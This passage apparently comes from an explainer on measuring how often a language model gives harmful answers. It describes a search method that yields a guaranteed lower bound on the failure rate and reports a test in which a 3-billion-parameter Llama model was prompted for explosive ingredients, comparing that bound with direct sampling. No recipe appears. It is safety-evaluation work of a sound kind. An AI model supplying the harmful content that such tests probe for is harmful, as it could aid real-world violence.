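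The total can never exceed the true failure rate, because unexplored branches can only add to the total. This lower bound is certain, rather than holding with 95% confidence, and a poor search only makes it lower. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. After generating 1,000 tokens, the program had a lower bound of 4.25 in 10 million. Direct sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers and gave a 95% interval from 0 to 0.052. The lower bound proves that the model can fail on this prompt, but the upper end of the direct-sampling interval is still more than 100,000 times higher.
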